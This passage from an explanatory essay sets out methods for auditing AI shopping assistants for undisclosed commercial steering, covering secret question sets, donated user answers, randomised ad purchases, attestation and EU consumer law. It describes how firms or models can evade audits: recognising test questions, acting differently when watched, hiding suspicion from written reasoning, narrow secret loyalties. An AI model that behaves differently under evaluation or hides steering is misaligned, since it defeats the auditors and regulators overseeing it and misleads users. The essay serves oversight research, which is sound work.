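Meta told Reuters that this was not misleading because it had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point about the ads it found, but a regulator who sees no scams under 50 search terms will assume that other terms would give similar results, and the deletions made that assumption unsafe. The operator of an assistant could likewise stop favouring Brand A in answers to a published audit's questions and keep favouring it in all other answers.

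Companies also give researchers data directly, and it can be wrong or incomplete. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention problems with data that Facebook supplied to academics through a project called Social Science One. The data left out about half of Facebook's US users. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, checked the APIs that TikTok and Meta offer to approved researchers. They ran one sock puppet on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election, collected more than 4,000 posts, and then looked for them through the research APIs. Up to about half of the posts were missing, as was up to 83% of the accompanying data. For one Instagram post, the browser had received 236 data fields, while Meta's research API offered 100.

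Two accounts with mostly political feeds are a narrow sample. Meta's research system also uses different post identifiers from Instagram, so the researchers had to match some posts by hand, and a failed match could look like a missing post. Both companies have since changed what they make available, but the European Commission has similar concerns. It has fined X €120 million over researchers' access to data and has preliminarily found TikTok and Meta in breach of the same rules.

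Privacy rules or poor engineering could explain many of these gaps. An auditor who accepts special access to an assistant should still compare some of its answers with those on the consumer website.

### Restricting access

In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who ran New York University's Ad Observatory. The project relied on volunteers who installed a browser extension that recorded the political ads they saw. Facebook said the extension collected data without permission and endangered users' privacy, and it cited its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. A senior official at the commission replied that the settlement did not forbid exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Mozilla, which had reviewed the extension's code, said it didn't collect users' personal posts or information about their friends.

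The law can also deter researchers before a company acts. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues were worried about the US law on unauthorised computer access. That law is now less of a risk, because the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021 and the Justice Department said in 2022 that it would avoid charging people for good-faith security research.

In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler argue that researchers have paid too little attention to anti-fraud law. A sock puppet may give a false name, age or location, and US law punishes some online deception. The three found this problem while planning a study of age-verification systems. They had dealt with the question of unauthorised access, but the study would still have involved giving the systems false information.

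US wire fraud normally involves a scheme to obtain money or property, and using an account to ask about running shoes is not obviously such a scheme. But researchers have little guidance, and other countries have different laws. Breaking a company's terms of service can also lead to a civil claim or a closed account.

An auditor who only wants to compare an assistant with a reference model may not need a false identity. One person can open an ordinary account in their own name and ask about a product such as shoes, though the company may recognise the name.

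### Choosing the test

In April 2025 Meta promoted its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, with a score that ranked second on LMArena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers from two models. The score came from an "experimental chat version", not the model people could download. Meta's announcement mentioned this, but many readers missed it. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

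LMArena said Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected, and changed its rules. Meta said it experiments with many custom versions of its models, and denied training them on test questions.

A company can also invite auditors to examine a version, API or account type that makes its assistant look impartial, which is another reason to test the product that customers use.

### Why a firm can pass a test it recognises

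A company that can tell which questions come from an auditor can turn the steering off for those questions and leave it on for customers. No analysis of the answers the auditor receives will reveal this, because they come from an unsteered assistant. The auditor needs other information, either about what customers see or about what the honest answers should be.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study how much it helps an auditor to know what honest answers look like. In their setup, a company makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and the auditor checks whether two groups get approval equally often. The auditor also has *prior knowledge*, a range of answers that an honest company could plausibly give. If the company knows that range, it can always pass by giving a set of answers that is both plausible and fair, as long as one exists.

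If an auditor uses open reference models, the audited company can download them too. If the company knows which models are on the panel and recognises the audit questions, it can measure how often the panel names Brand A and make its own assistant match that rate. The auditor therefore has to keep at least the questions secret until the answers are in, then publish everything so that others can check the result. To show that nobody altered the plan, the auditor can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it before the audit begins.

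Private data makes cheating harder, but how much harder depends on the task. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits with census records and photographs of celebrities, giving the auditor between 100 and 5,000 cases with known answers. When the task was detecting smiles, the amount of unfairness a company could hide fell to zero as the auditor's data grew. In the other three settings, the company could still hide some unfairness however much data the auditor had. Honest models make mistakes on harder tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate some wrong answers, and a cheating company can pass off manipulated answers as ordinary mistakes.

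These results depend on an honest company's answers falling within the auditor's range. That is difficult to establish for shopping advice, because questions such as which running shoes to buy have no agreed list of correct answers. The approach is more promising for questions with a clearly better answer, such as a choice between two similar flights at very different prices.

#### Hiding the questions in a larger set

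A company may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. Godinot and colleagues give the example of an audit with 400 cases, half from each of two groups, where the difference in approval rates is one percentage point above the permitted limit. Changing two decisions would be enough. Similarly, if an assistant names Brand A in 124 of 200 answers and the auditor would accept 110, the company has to remove the name from only 14.

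To catch this, the auditor can include check questions whose ordinary answers are already known. If the company changes $m$ of $n$ answers, the chance that at least one of $k$ check questions exposes it is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

where $q$ is the chance that the company fails to spot a check question. With 14 of 200 answers changed and $q$ at 0.8, five check questions would expose the company 25% of the time and twenty would do so 68% of the time. But the formula assumes that the same question always gets the same answer, so with an assistant the auditor would have to compare rates over many repeats.

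Godinot and colleagues propose a way to make each check more effective:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of cases.
2. The company records its decision on every case and commits to the record cryptographically, so that it can't alter it later.
3. The auditor looks up a random selection, using a technique called *private information retrieval* that hides which entries the auditor reads.

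Looking up an entry takes less than four seconds, even in an eight-gigabyte database. With 50 check questions, the chance of catching a cheating company rose from 68% to 90% in the most favourable simulation and from 1.5% to 2.8% in the least favourable, where one group was very small.

These gains depend on how cautious the company is. The published figures for the new method assume the company removes the whole difference between the groups, while those for the ordinary audit assume it removes only half, which is just enough to pass. A company that removed half in both cases would be certain to pass the ordinary audit but would have only a roughly even chance of passing the new one, and the check questions would be no more likely to expose it in the new audit than in the ordinary one.

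The method also needs a regulator who can make the company take part. The company knows that the whole set is for an audit, so it could answer every question with an unsteered model, and only the check questions would expose this. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes another approach that uses verifiable computation to detect when a provider has not run a model as it should, while keeping the model confidential. This could reveal a secret substitution, but not a preference for Brand A already in the approved model.

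#### Asking for an explanation

An assistant's explanation of why it recommended Brand A is unreliable. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) explains why by comparing a remote service to a nightclub bouncer. A bouncer who turns someone away because of their skin colour will give some other reason, such as their shoes. That person can check that the reason fits the facts, but not that it was the real one.

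Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single explanation can't expose a service that hides the real reason for its decision, because some innocent rule would always have led to the same decision. Several explanations may contradict one another, but in their tests a user had little chance of noticing. The proof assumes that the user sees only decisions and explanations, as an assistant's user does.

Auditors can test an assistant for brand bias by swapping the brand names on a product page, much as they could test bouncers for racial bias by sending in people who differ only in skin colour. They can also check the reasons an assistant gives. If it says it chose Brand A's shoe for its low weight, the auditor can offer it a lighter shoe from another brand. If the assistant still picks Brand A, the reason it gave was incomplete, though this could be an honest mistake.

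### Models that recognise tests

A language model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do so. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which came from tests. The researchers scored each model by *AUROC*, the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5.

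The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google outscored its predecessors, and all three companies have released stronger models since. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found lower scores for open models. Its best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study, and models with two billion parameters or fewer scored close to chance. The four open models in Li and colleagues' study scored 0.78 to 0.81, so scores evidently depend on the transcripts and how researchers ask the question.

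Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper limit, because asking a model whether it is being tested makes it more likely to notice a test. They also used mostly standard benchmarks, which probably look less natural than an eight-word shopping question with a spelling mistake.

Models sometimes suspect, unprompted, that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's internal activity showed signs of suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The forum overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* argues that models increasingly keep such suspicions out of their written reasoning, so reading that reasoning is not a reliable check.

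A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to an auditor only if it changes the model's answers. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. This does not show that a model would also stop favouring Brand A, but if it did, an audit could greatly understate the steering. Suppose steering adds 17 percentage points to Brand A's rate except when the model treats a question as a test, which it does for 80% of audit questions and 15% of customers' questions. Steering would then add an average of 14.5 points for customers but only 3.4 in the audit. Detecting the smaller effect would take about 18 times as many answers.

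The most obvious remedy is to use real people's questions. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes replaying the beginnings of real conversations and having a new model write the next reply. Outsiders can't see those private conversations, but *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public collections could replace them.

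Long conversations complicate an audit because the earlier replies may come from another model. Li and colleagues found that every judging model rated Claude's conversations as more like real use than GPT's or Gemini's. Regenerating up to the last nine messages didn't remove the difference. Single questions avoid this problem because they contain no earlier replies.

### Defences and their costs

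| What the firm or model does | Defence | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats audit accounts differently | Compare their answers with those that real users donate | Recruiting volunteers and protecting their privacy | Volunteers may be unlike other users |
| Corrects answers to known questions | Add new secret questions in every round | A large pool of questions, with fewer repeats of each | The firm may recognise the account instead |
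| Changes the system during the audit | Start unannounced and continue afterwards | Months of collection | The firm may notice the traffic |
| Supplies incomplete data | Check a sample against what users see | Separate collection through ordinary accounts | A small sample misses rare omissions |
| Blocks or threatens researchers | Legal protection for good-faith research | New laws or company commitments, with rules against misuse | The firm can still make access slow or difficult |
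| Offers a special version | Test the ordinary consumer product | Slower collection | Customers may not all get the same version |
| Recognises a test from its wording | Use real users' questions and vary the wording | Less control over the topic | Newer models may recognise these too |

Some laws entitle researchers to company data, and some AI companies let outside assessors work inside the company. An auditor without such access has to rely mostly on secret questions and volunteers.

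**Secret questions** stop being secret when the auditor first asks them, because the company can keep a record. Repeating the same set every month helps to measure change, but it also gives the company time to find and correct those answers. The auditor can deal with this by drawing a new random set from the same pool each time and asking it alongside the old one:

$$\text{sign of patching} = \text{gap}_{\text{new questions}} - \text{gap}_{\text{old questions}}$$

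Suppose the gap on the old questions falls from 15 points to 3, while the gap on the new ones is still 15. Since both sets come from the same pool, the only systematic difference is that the company has already seen the old set. If the 12-point difference is too large to be due to chance, the company has probably corrected particular answers, whether to deceive the auditor or to respond to a complaint. The same comparison would have helped Japan's regulators, who could have kept some search terms in reserve.

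Varying the questions also gives the auditor a better chance of finding steering that occurs only in certain conversations, though detecting rare steering can require an impractical number of answers. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that loyalties active only under narrow conditions escaped black-box audits when the auditor didn't know whom they favoured, and usually even when the auditor did.

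**Donated answers** are the nearest equivalent to measuring a car's exhaust on the road. Volunteers can share past conversations, which the company had no reason to expect would be audited. The auditor then asks the assistant the same questions from an audit account, preferably within hours, before the product changes. If Brand A appears in 30% of the donated answers and 20% of the auditor's, about 290 independent answers in each set would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

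Such a difference could also come from memory, location or the type of subscription. For a cleaner comparison, some volunteers can ask the auditor's questions in new chats with memory off, at the same time as an audit account in the same country and on the same plan. But the company might recognise those questions, so it makes sense to collect both kinds of answer.

People tell assistants about their health, money and relationships, so volunteers need to be able to remove conversations before sharing the rest, which makes the sample less complete. Bekavac and Mayer note a similar problem with donated social media data, which can miss posts that have disappeared by the time researchers collect them. People who volunteer may also be unusually interested in technology or suspicious of the company.

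If the volunteers and the audit accounts get similar answers, the company probably isn't treating the auditor differently, though it could still be favouring Brand A for both.

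## Linking a difference to a commercial interest

Suppose an assistant names Brand A more often than any reference model does, tests for other explanations don't account for the gap, and volunteers get the same answers as the auditor. The auditor still doesn't know whether the gap has anything to do with money. The auditor might make five different claims about the gap, each of which requires evidence that the previous one doesn't.

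| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The systems differ | A gap larger than chance and larger than the usual spread among unsteered models | The cause could be entirely innocent |
| The difference favours the company or its partners | Larger gaps for partners than for similar brands that aren't partners | Partners may simply be better or better known |
| The answers change when the commercial relationship changes | Rates before and after a deal starts or ends, with controls that had no deal | Something else may have happened at the same time |
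| The company's systems caused the change | Payment or ad status assigned at random, or an internal test that switches one component off | Nobody at the company may have known |
| The company meant it | Instructions, contracts, internal messages or testimony | Staff may have acted without approval |

American Airlines is a rare case where the public reached the last row of this table, because the airline's president told Congress why it had built its booking system. An auditor who has only an assistant's answers will usually have to stop much earlier.

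### Whether the gap favours partners

The auditor needs a list of the company's commercial interests before looking at the results. The list should include the company's own products, investors, shopping partners and advertisers. There are now so many advertisers that finding a favored brand among them is only weak evidence of commercial steering. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers on ChatGPT in October 2026, up from 20,000 in late August.

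Suppose 60 of the 100 brands in a category advertise, and the auditor finds that the assistant favours ten brands, seven of them advertisers. This is weak evidence of commercial steering, because ten brands chosen at random would include seven or more advertisers over a third of the time. The auditor should instead compare the average gap for advertisers with the average gap for equally famous brands that don't advertise.

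How much a brand advertises is more informative than whether it advertises at all. Outsiders can count a brand's ads even though they can't see its budget. In SE Ranking's sample of ChatGPT ads, the meal company Hungryroot had 79.92% of the food and drink ads, and Booking.com had 62.57% of the travel ads. If advertising bought recommendations, these brands would be sensible places to look first. But if the assistant favored Hungryroot much more than the reference models did, and showed no such difference for its rivals, the reason could still be that Hungryroot is good, or that the ad system chooses it because it suits so many conversations.

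### Accounts with and without ads

Comparing ChatGPT's free tier with a paid, ad-free tier may not isolate the effect of ads, because the paid tier may run a better model. OpenAI announced in February that free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer daily messages, which allows a cleaner comparison. An auditor could open 40 free accounts, choose 20 at random to opt out of ads, and ask all 40 the same questions while staying well below the lower message limit. Because the opt-outs are chosen at random, the two groups would otherwise differ only by chance.

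If the accounts with ads recommend advertisers more often, being in the ad-supported group caused the difference. The auditor would have to measure this over many answers, because two ChatGPT answers to the same shopping question have few products in common anyway.

Steering that occurs only when an ad appears would be hard to detect this way. SE Ranking found an ad on 25.94% of commercial questions, so an eight-point boost for the advertiser in those answers would average out to about two points across all commercial answers. Looking only at answers that came with an ad would avoid this dilution, but it could confuse cause and effect. The ad system matches ads to the conversation, so Brand A's ad might appear because the answer already recommended Brand A.

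An auditor should check for ads before using health or politics as an ad-free control. OpenAI said in February that ads would not be eligible to appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as these, but in July SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of its healthcare questions and 28.76% of its questions on news and politics. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its rule, because it announced the rule for the initial test and many of the "news" questions were about newspaper subscriptions.

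No result from these comparisons can rule out a preference that OpenAI applies to everybody. For that, the auditor needs a comparison over time.

### Before and after a deal

The simplest version tracks recommendations of one brand. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published on 16 September 2026, named HubSpot and Shopify as the first partners to build ChatGPT ads into their own software. An auditor with ChatGPT answers saved from that summer could check whether it has since become more likely to recommend HubSpot over rival customer-management software.

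A rise would need careful interpretation. News of the partnership itself may have made HubSpot more prominent on the web, and a reference model that searches the live web would help to measure that. The companies had presumably been negotiating for some time, so any favouritism could have started before the announcement. Brands also choose when to advertise, and a shoe company tends to buy ads when it launches a shoe, which is also when reviewers write about it. Following brands that stop advertising also helps, because an increase that begins and ends with a contract is harder to attribute to other causes.

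For most brands, the difficulty is finding out when the advertising began. This should soon be easier in the EU. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), OpenAI will have to publish a searchable record of each ad's content, advertiser, dates, targeting and reach, and keep each entry for a year after the ad last appears.

### The launch of ChatGPT ads, country by country

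ChatGPT's ads started on different dates in different countries, which helps an auditor tell their effect from that of a new model. If answers change in every country on the same day, the cause is probably a new model, while changes that follow each country's own launch date point to the ads. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's announcements. The number of European markets comes from Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, and the autumn totals come from The Information and EconoTimes.

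| Date in 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|
| 16 January | OpenAI announces that ads are coming |
| 9 February | Test begins in the US |
| 26 March | OpenAI says Canada, Australia and New Zealand will follow within weeks |
| 7 May | OpenAI announces plans for the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea |
| 11 August | OpenAI confirms that ads have launched in those five countries |
| August | Ads reach 31 European markets |
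| 31 August | Over 40 countries, with self-service buying opening across India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa |
| September | 63 countries |
| October | 89 countries |

(The Information puts the October total at 83, but 26 more than 63 is 89, which is also EconoTimes' figure.)

Several of these dates are for announcements rather than launches, so an auditor should record when the first ad appears in each country. Fewer countries remain without ads each month, and they may differ from the others in ways that affect shopping advice. Countries that already have ads are poor substitutes for them because any effect there may still be growing.

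The auditor uses the launch dates to compare how much answers changed in a country that got ads with how much they changed in one that didn't, then makes the same comparison for the reference model. Suppose Brand A starts advertising in Country X as soon as ads launch there, while Country Y has no ads. The figures are invented and give the share of answers that name Brand A.

| | Before | After | Change |
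|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, Country X | 30% | 41% | +11 |
| Assistant, Country Y | 28% | 34% | +6 |
| Reference, Country X | 33% | 37% | +4 |
| Reference, Country Y | 31% | 34% | +3 |

$$(11 - 6) - (4 - 3) = 4 \text{ points}$$

Brand A gained 5 points more in Country X than in Country Y in the assistant's answers. A new model released in both countries wouldn't explain this if it affected them equally. The reference shows a difference of 1 point, perhaps because of good local reviews, which leaves 4 points unexplained.

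The calculation assumes that, without ads, the difference between the two countries would have changed by the same amount for the assistant as for the reference. This could easily be false. For example, if OpenAI improved its search of Country X's shops in the same month, the assistant would have found Brand A more often but the reference would not have. The auditor can test the assumption by repeating the calculation with two rounds from before the launch, and again with a similar brand that never advertised. Both results should be close to zero if the assumption holds.

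In Country Y, which has no ads, the assistant's rate rose 3 points more than the reference's. This could happen if OpenAI had trained a preference for Brand A into the model it uses everywhere. The calculation subtracts those 3 points, so an auditor who published only the final 4 points would hide evidence of a possible preference.

Detecting those 4 points with 80% power would take about 8,700 independent answers for each of the eight percentages, or nearly 70,000 in all. Asking the same questions before and after reduces the number needed, but the realistic option is to pool many advertisers and test whether they gained on average.

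### Buying ads at random

In all of these designs, someone else decides who advertises and when. An auditor who buys the ads can randomize that decision, much as researchers bought Facebook ads to study who saw them. This is feasible because OpenAI opened its Ads Manager to small businesses in May.

1. Recruit 40 small companies whose products ChatGPT already recommends now and then.
2. Measure how often it recommends each one, over several rounds.
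3. Draw 20 at random and pay for their ads, which each company places from its own account so that OpenAI doesn't see a single suspicious customer.
4. Measure again, and compare the average change for the 20 with the average change for the other 20.

Because the draw is random, quality, fame and timing can't systematically favour the advertisers. If the changes normally vary by about 4 points from product to product, 20 products in each group give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 3.6 points.

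SE Ranking ran 48 ads for about two weeks and got more than 97,000 views, but roughly half went to the two largest of its eight groups of ads, and some of the other groups hardly ran. If the same happened here, the auditor would have to keep all 20 products in the experiment, even those whose ads nobody saw. Dropping them would spoil the experiment, because OpenAI's system would then be choosing the advertisers again.

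A clear rise would be strong evidence that buying ads affects the answers. The effect might be indirect, since people who click on an ad may later write about the product, so the auditor would want to check whether the reference models' rates rose too. Finding no rise would be weaker evidence that the company doesn't sell favourable treatment, because it would more likely sell it to a large retailer through a private contract than to 20 small shops through a web form.

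### Two marketing studies

Two marketing companies have published large datasets that seem relevant to whether advertising affects ChatGPT's answers. Both companies sell services that track how brands appear in AI answers, and neither had a reference model.

Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* analysed 206,412 answers involving 43 brands, from 14 November 2025 to 22 January 2026. From about 1 December, the average number of citations per answer rose from 5.7 to 10.4. Seer Interactive called this a "smoking gun" and concluded that OpenAI had spent more than six weeks secretly preparing ChatGPT for advertising.

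The jump in citations is large, and it's reasonable to believe that something changed in early December, but nothing in the data connects the jump to advertising. A new model or a change to web search could also add citations. The baseline covers only 17 days in November, just before the Christmas shopping season. Seer Interactive reports p-values below 0.01, which are evidence that the change wasn't due to chance but don't identify its cause.

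The data also ended 18 days before the first ads appeared, so Seer Interactive couldn't compare brands that advertised with brands that didn't. The changes it found don't test its interpretation, which could have fit almost any result. It read a December rise in the share of answers that mentioned the tracked brands as testing, the fall that followed as creating scarcity before selling ads, and a one-day jump when OpenAI announced the ads as a possible "showcase".

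Two of the other findings are weaker than they look. Seer Interactive reports that 24 of 43 brands (55.8%) lost visibility. If each brand had been equally likely to rise or fall, 24 or more would have fallen about a quarter of the time. It also reports that the share of "advice" questions grew by 31%. But a tracking tool presumably sends its own questions, so the tool's questions may have changed, which could itself affect how often brands appear.

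A single reference model with web search, given the same questions throughout, would have helped a lot. If its answers had shifted in December too, the season or the questions would have been the likely cause.

A study by SE Ranking, which put 50,006 commercial questions to ChatGPT in the US on 23 July 2026, seems to point the other way. Of the 12,974 answers that came with an ad, only 4.44% named the advertiser. This is good evidence against the crudest form of steering, in which anyone who buys an ad gets a mention in the answer above it.

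The 4.44% figure doesn't rule out an effect from advertising, because nobody knows what it would have been without the ads. If these advertisers would otherwise have appeared in 3% of the answers, advertising would account for nearly a third of their mentions. We should also expect a low figure from this set of ads. About one in seven were no more relevant to the question than a randomly chosen ad, and at least 13.56% came from BestMoney, a comparison site, which there is little reason to name in an answer about the best pet insurance.

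SE Ranking found that Google's AI Mode cited advertisers more often than ChatGPT did, in 11.53% of cases. That isn't evidence that Google favours them, since the two services have different advertisers and may cite different numbers of sources. If a reference model answered the same 50,006 questions, the auditor could check whether ChatGPT names each advertiser more often than the reference model does, and whether the same is true of similar companies that don't advertise.

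### Why answers can't reveal the layer responsible

Even a successful experiment with bought ads would not show how the payment changed the answers. It could have worked through the system prompt, the search ranking, the model's training or the software that picks each word. Camargo's proof shows that answers alone aren't enough to tell a preference in the model from one that software adds afterwards.

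Suppose a model would name Brand A with a probability of 20%, B with 50% and C with 30%, and the operator wants 40%, 35% and 25%. Steering software can make this change by multiplying the three probabilities by 2, 0.7 and about 0.83. Another company's model might learn the same adjusted probabilities from its training data and run without steering software. If the two products give every possible next word the same probability at each step, they also give every whole answer the same probability, so asking more questions won't distinguish them.

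Camargo presents no evidence that any major company does this. The result is a problem for honest companies as well as auditors, because OpenAI, for example, can't use ChatGPT's answers to prove that no steering software exists. Settling the matter requires other evidence, such as the model's weights, its word probabilities, response times or access to the servers. Some layers leave more traces than others. A hidden instruction can leak and a search leaves links, while an adjustment to word probabilities adds nothing to the text that the model reads.

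The proof applies only to observing a system that stays the same. An auditor can still learn what happens when something changes, so buying ads at random can show that payment affects the answers, even though the responsible layer remains unknown.

### Who can look inside

The question about layers is fairly easy to answer with access to the company's systems. An engineer can ask the assistant the same questions with and without the suspected component, and the difference between the answers is the steering from that component. This test doesn't require a reference model. Preferences from training are harder to isolate because there may be no version of the model without them, but the company will have records of what it rewarded. Contracts and internal messages are the best evidence of what anyone intended.

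#### European regulators and researchers

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", which puts it under the strictest level of the EU's Digital Services Act (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra rules. The Commission gains powers to investigate how the service and any related systems work, and will supervise it together with Ireland's media regulator. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that OpenAI will also need an independent audit every year and that regulators can force it to give them data.

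Outside researchers also get some access. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that officially vetted researchers can request internal data to study "systemic risks", while others, including those at non-profits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues count risks to online shoppers among the systemic risks, so a study of shopping advice might qualify.

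It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT these rules cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the EU designated it as a search engine, and that the 159.1 million monthly users in its declaration are people who use its search function. When ChatGPT recommends a shoe without searching the web, OpenAI could argue that the answer falls outside the rules. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system, but nobody has tested that argument.

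The process may also be slow. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications from researchers by the end of 2025, and that six had been withdrawn. The shopping site Temu received its fine about two years after its designation.

#### Consumer law

Laws against misleading consumers apply to more companies, and they cover undisclosed payment more directly. Camargo cites the US Federal Trade Commission's guidance on endorsements, which calls for disclosure when a commercial relationship could affect how people interpret a recommendation. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires companies to clearly disclose paid advertising in search results and payment for a higher ranking. Courts would have to decide whether a sentence in a chatbot's answer counts as a search result or an endorsement.

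Neither the directive nor the US ban on deceptive practices generally requires proof that the company meant to mislead anyone, so an authority may be able to act on evidence that payment changed the answers. An authority can also demand documents, which an outside auditor can't. The auditor may help most by giving an authority a good enough reason to demand them.

The EU's AI Act forbids some manipulative techniques, but only when they distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Camargo doubts that undisclosed steering would automatically meet those conditions, since the effect on any one user could be tiny.

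#### Assessors inside the company

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that will assess it from within: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. All four specialise in the safety or inner workings of AI models, so there's no reason to assume any of them will examine shopping advice. An assessor with the right scope could settle a lot by checking whether any data about advertisers reaches the system that writes the answers.

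#### Proof of what software ran

Camargo also discusses *attestation*, in which the company runs its assistant on protected hardware that signs a statement about the software in use. The statement contains a *hash* of each component, a short code that changes if anyone alters the component. Authorised auditors could inspect a version of the assistant, then check that the version serving customers has the same hashes. This would make it much harder for the company to give customers a different assistant from the one auditors inspected.

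Attestation's usefulness depends on what it covers. Camargo's first formula covers the model, the rules for adjusting its output, the word-selection settings and the surrounding code. It doesn't separately list the system prompt or the web search, two of the easiest places to favour a partner, but a later, longer list includes both. Attestation also can't show that the approved software is fair, because a model trained to prefer Brand A would still have a valid hash.

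### What to publish

An audit report should contain enough for a sceptical reader to repeat the work, and enough for the company to dispute it:

- the plan, with proof of its date, including the main outcome and the list of suspected partners
- the dates, country, tier and account settings, and whether the accounts saw ads
- the exact version of every reference model, and why the auditor chose it
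- the questions and all the answers, with volunteers' personal details removed
- the rate for every system and brand tested, with margins of error, and not only the gaps that turned out to be large
- how often the method detected planted steering, and how often it raised a false alarm
- each known commercial relationship, when it began and how the auditor found out
- the explanations that the auditor couldn't test
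- who paid for the audit, and whether the auditor sells anything that benefits from the result

The main finding should be no stronger than the evidence for it. "ChatGPT is biased towards Brand A" is too vague, because ChatGPT may behave differently next month or in another country. Others can check a statement such as "In September, free accounts in Germany named Brand A in 41% of answers, against 29–35% for four reference models." *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* makes the related point that an audit of answers measures how often a system names a brand, and that it would take data on consumers to show that the brand gained a market advantage.

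The company should see the results before publication, but only after the auditor has finished collecting answers, so that the company can't change those answers. It's best to ask the company specific questions. Did the model, the system prompt or the search ranking change between these dates? Does any agreement with Brand A mention how the brand appears in answers? Would the company rerun the questions with the suspected component switched off, and let somebody watch?

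The report should print the company's reply in full, on a separate page if it is long, and test any claims that can be tested. If the company blames a model update, the answers to the control questions should have changed on the same day. If it blames the reference models, the auditor can publish the result without the model it objects to. A refusal to reply isn't evidence of guilt, since companies have ordinary reasons to keep contracts private.

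The auditor should then ask the questions again a few months later. If the gap has gone, the company may have removed deliberate steering or fixed an honest mistake, and the auditor can't tell which from the answers. If the gap is still there, the company can no longer say it didn't know about it.
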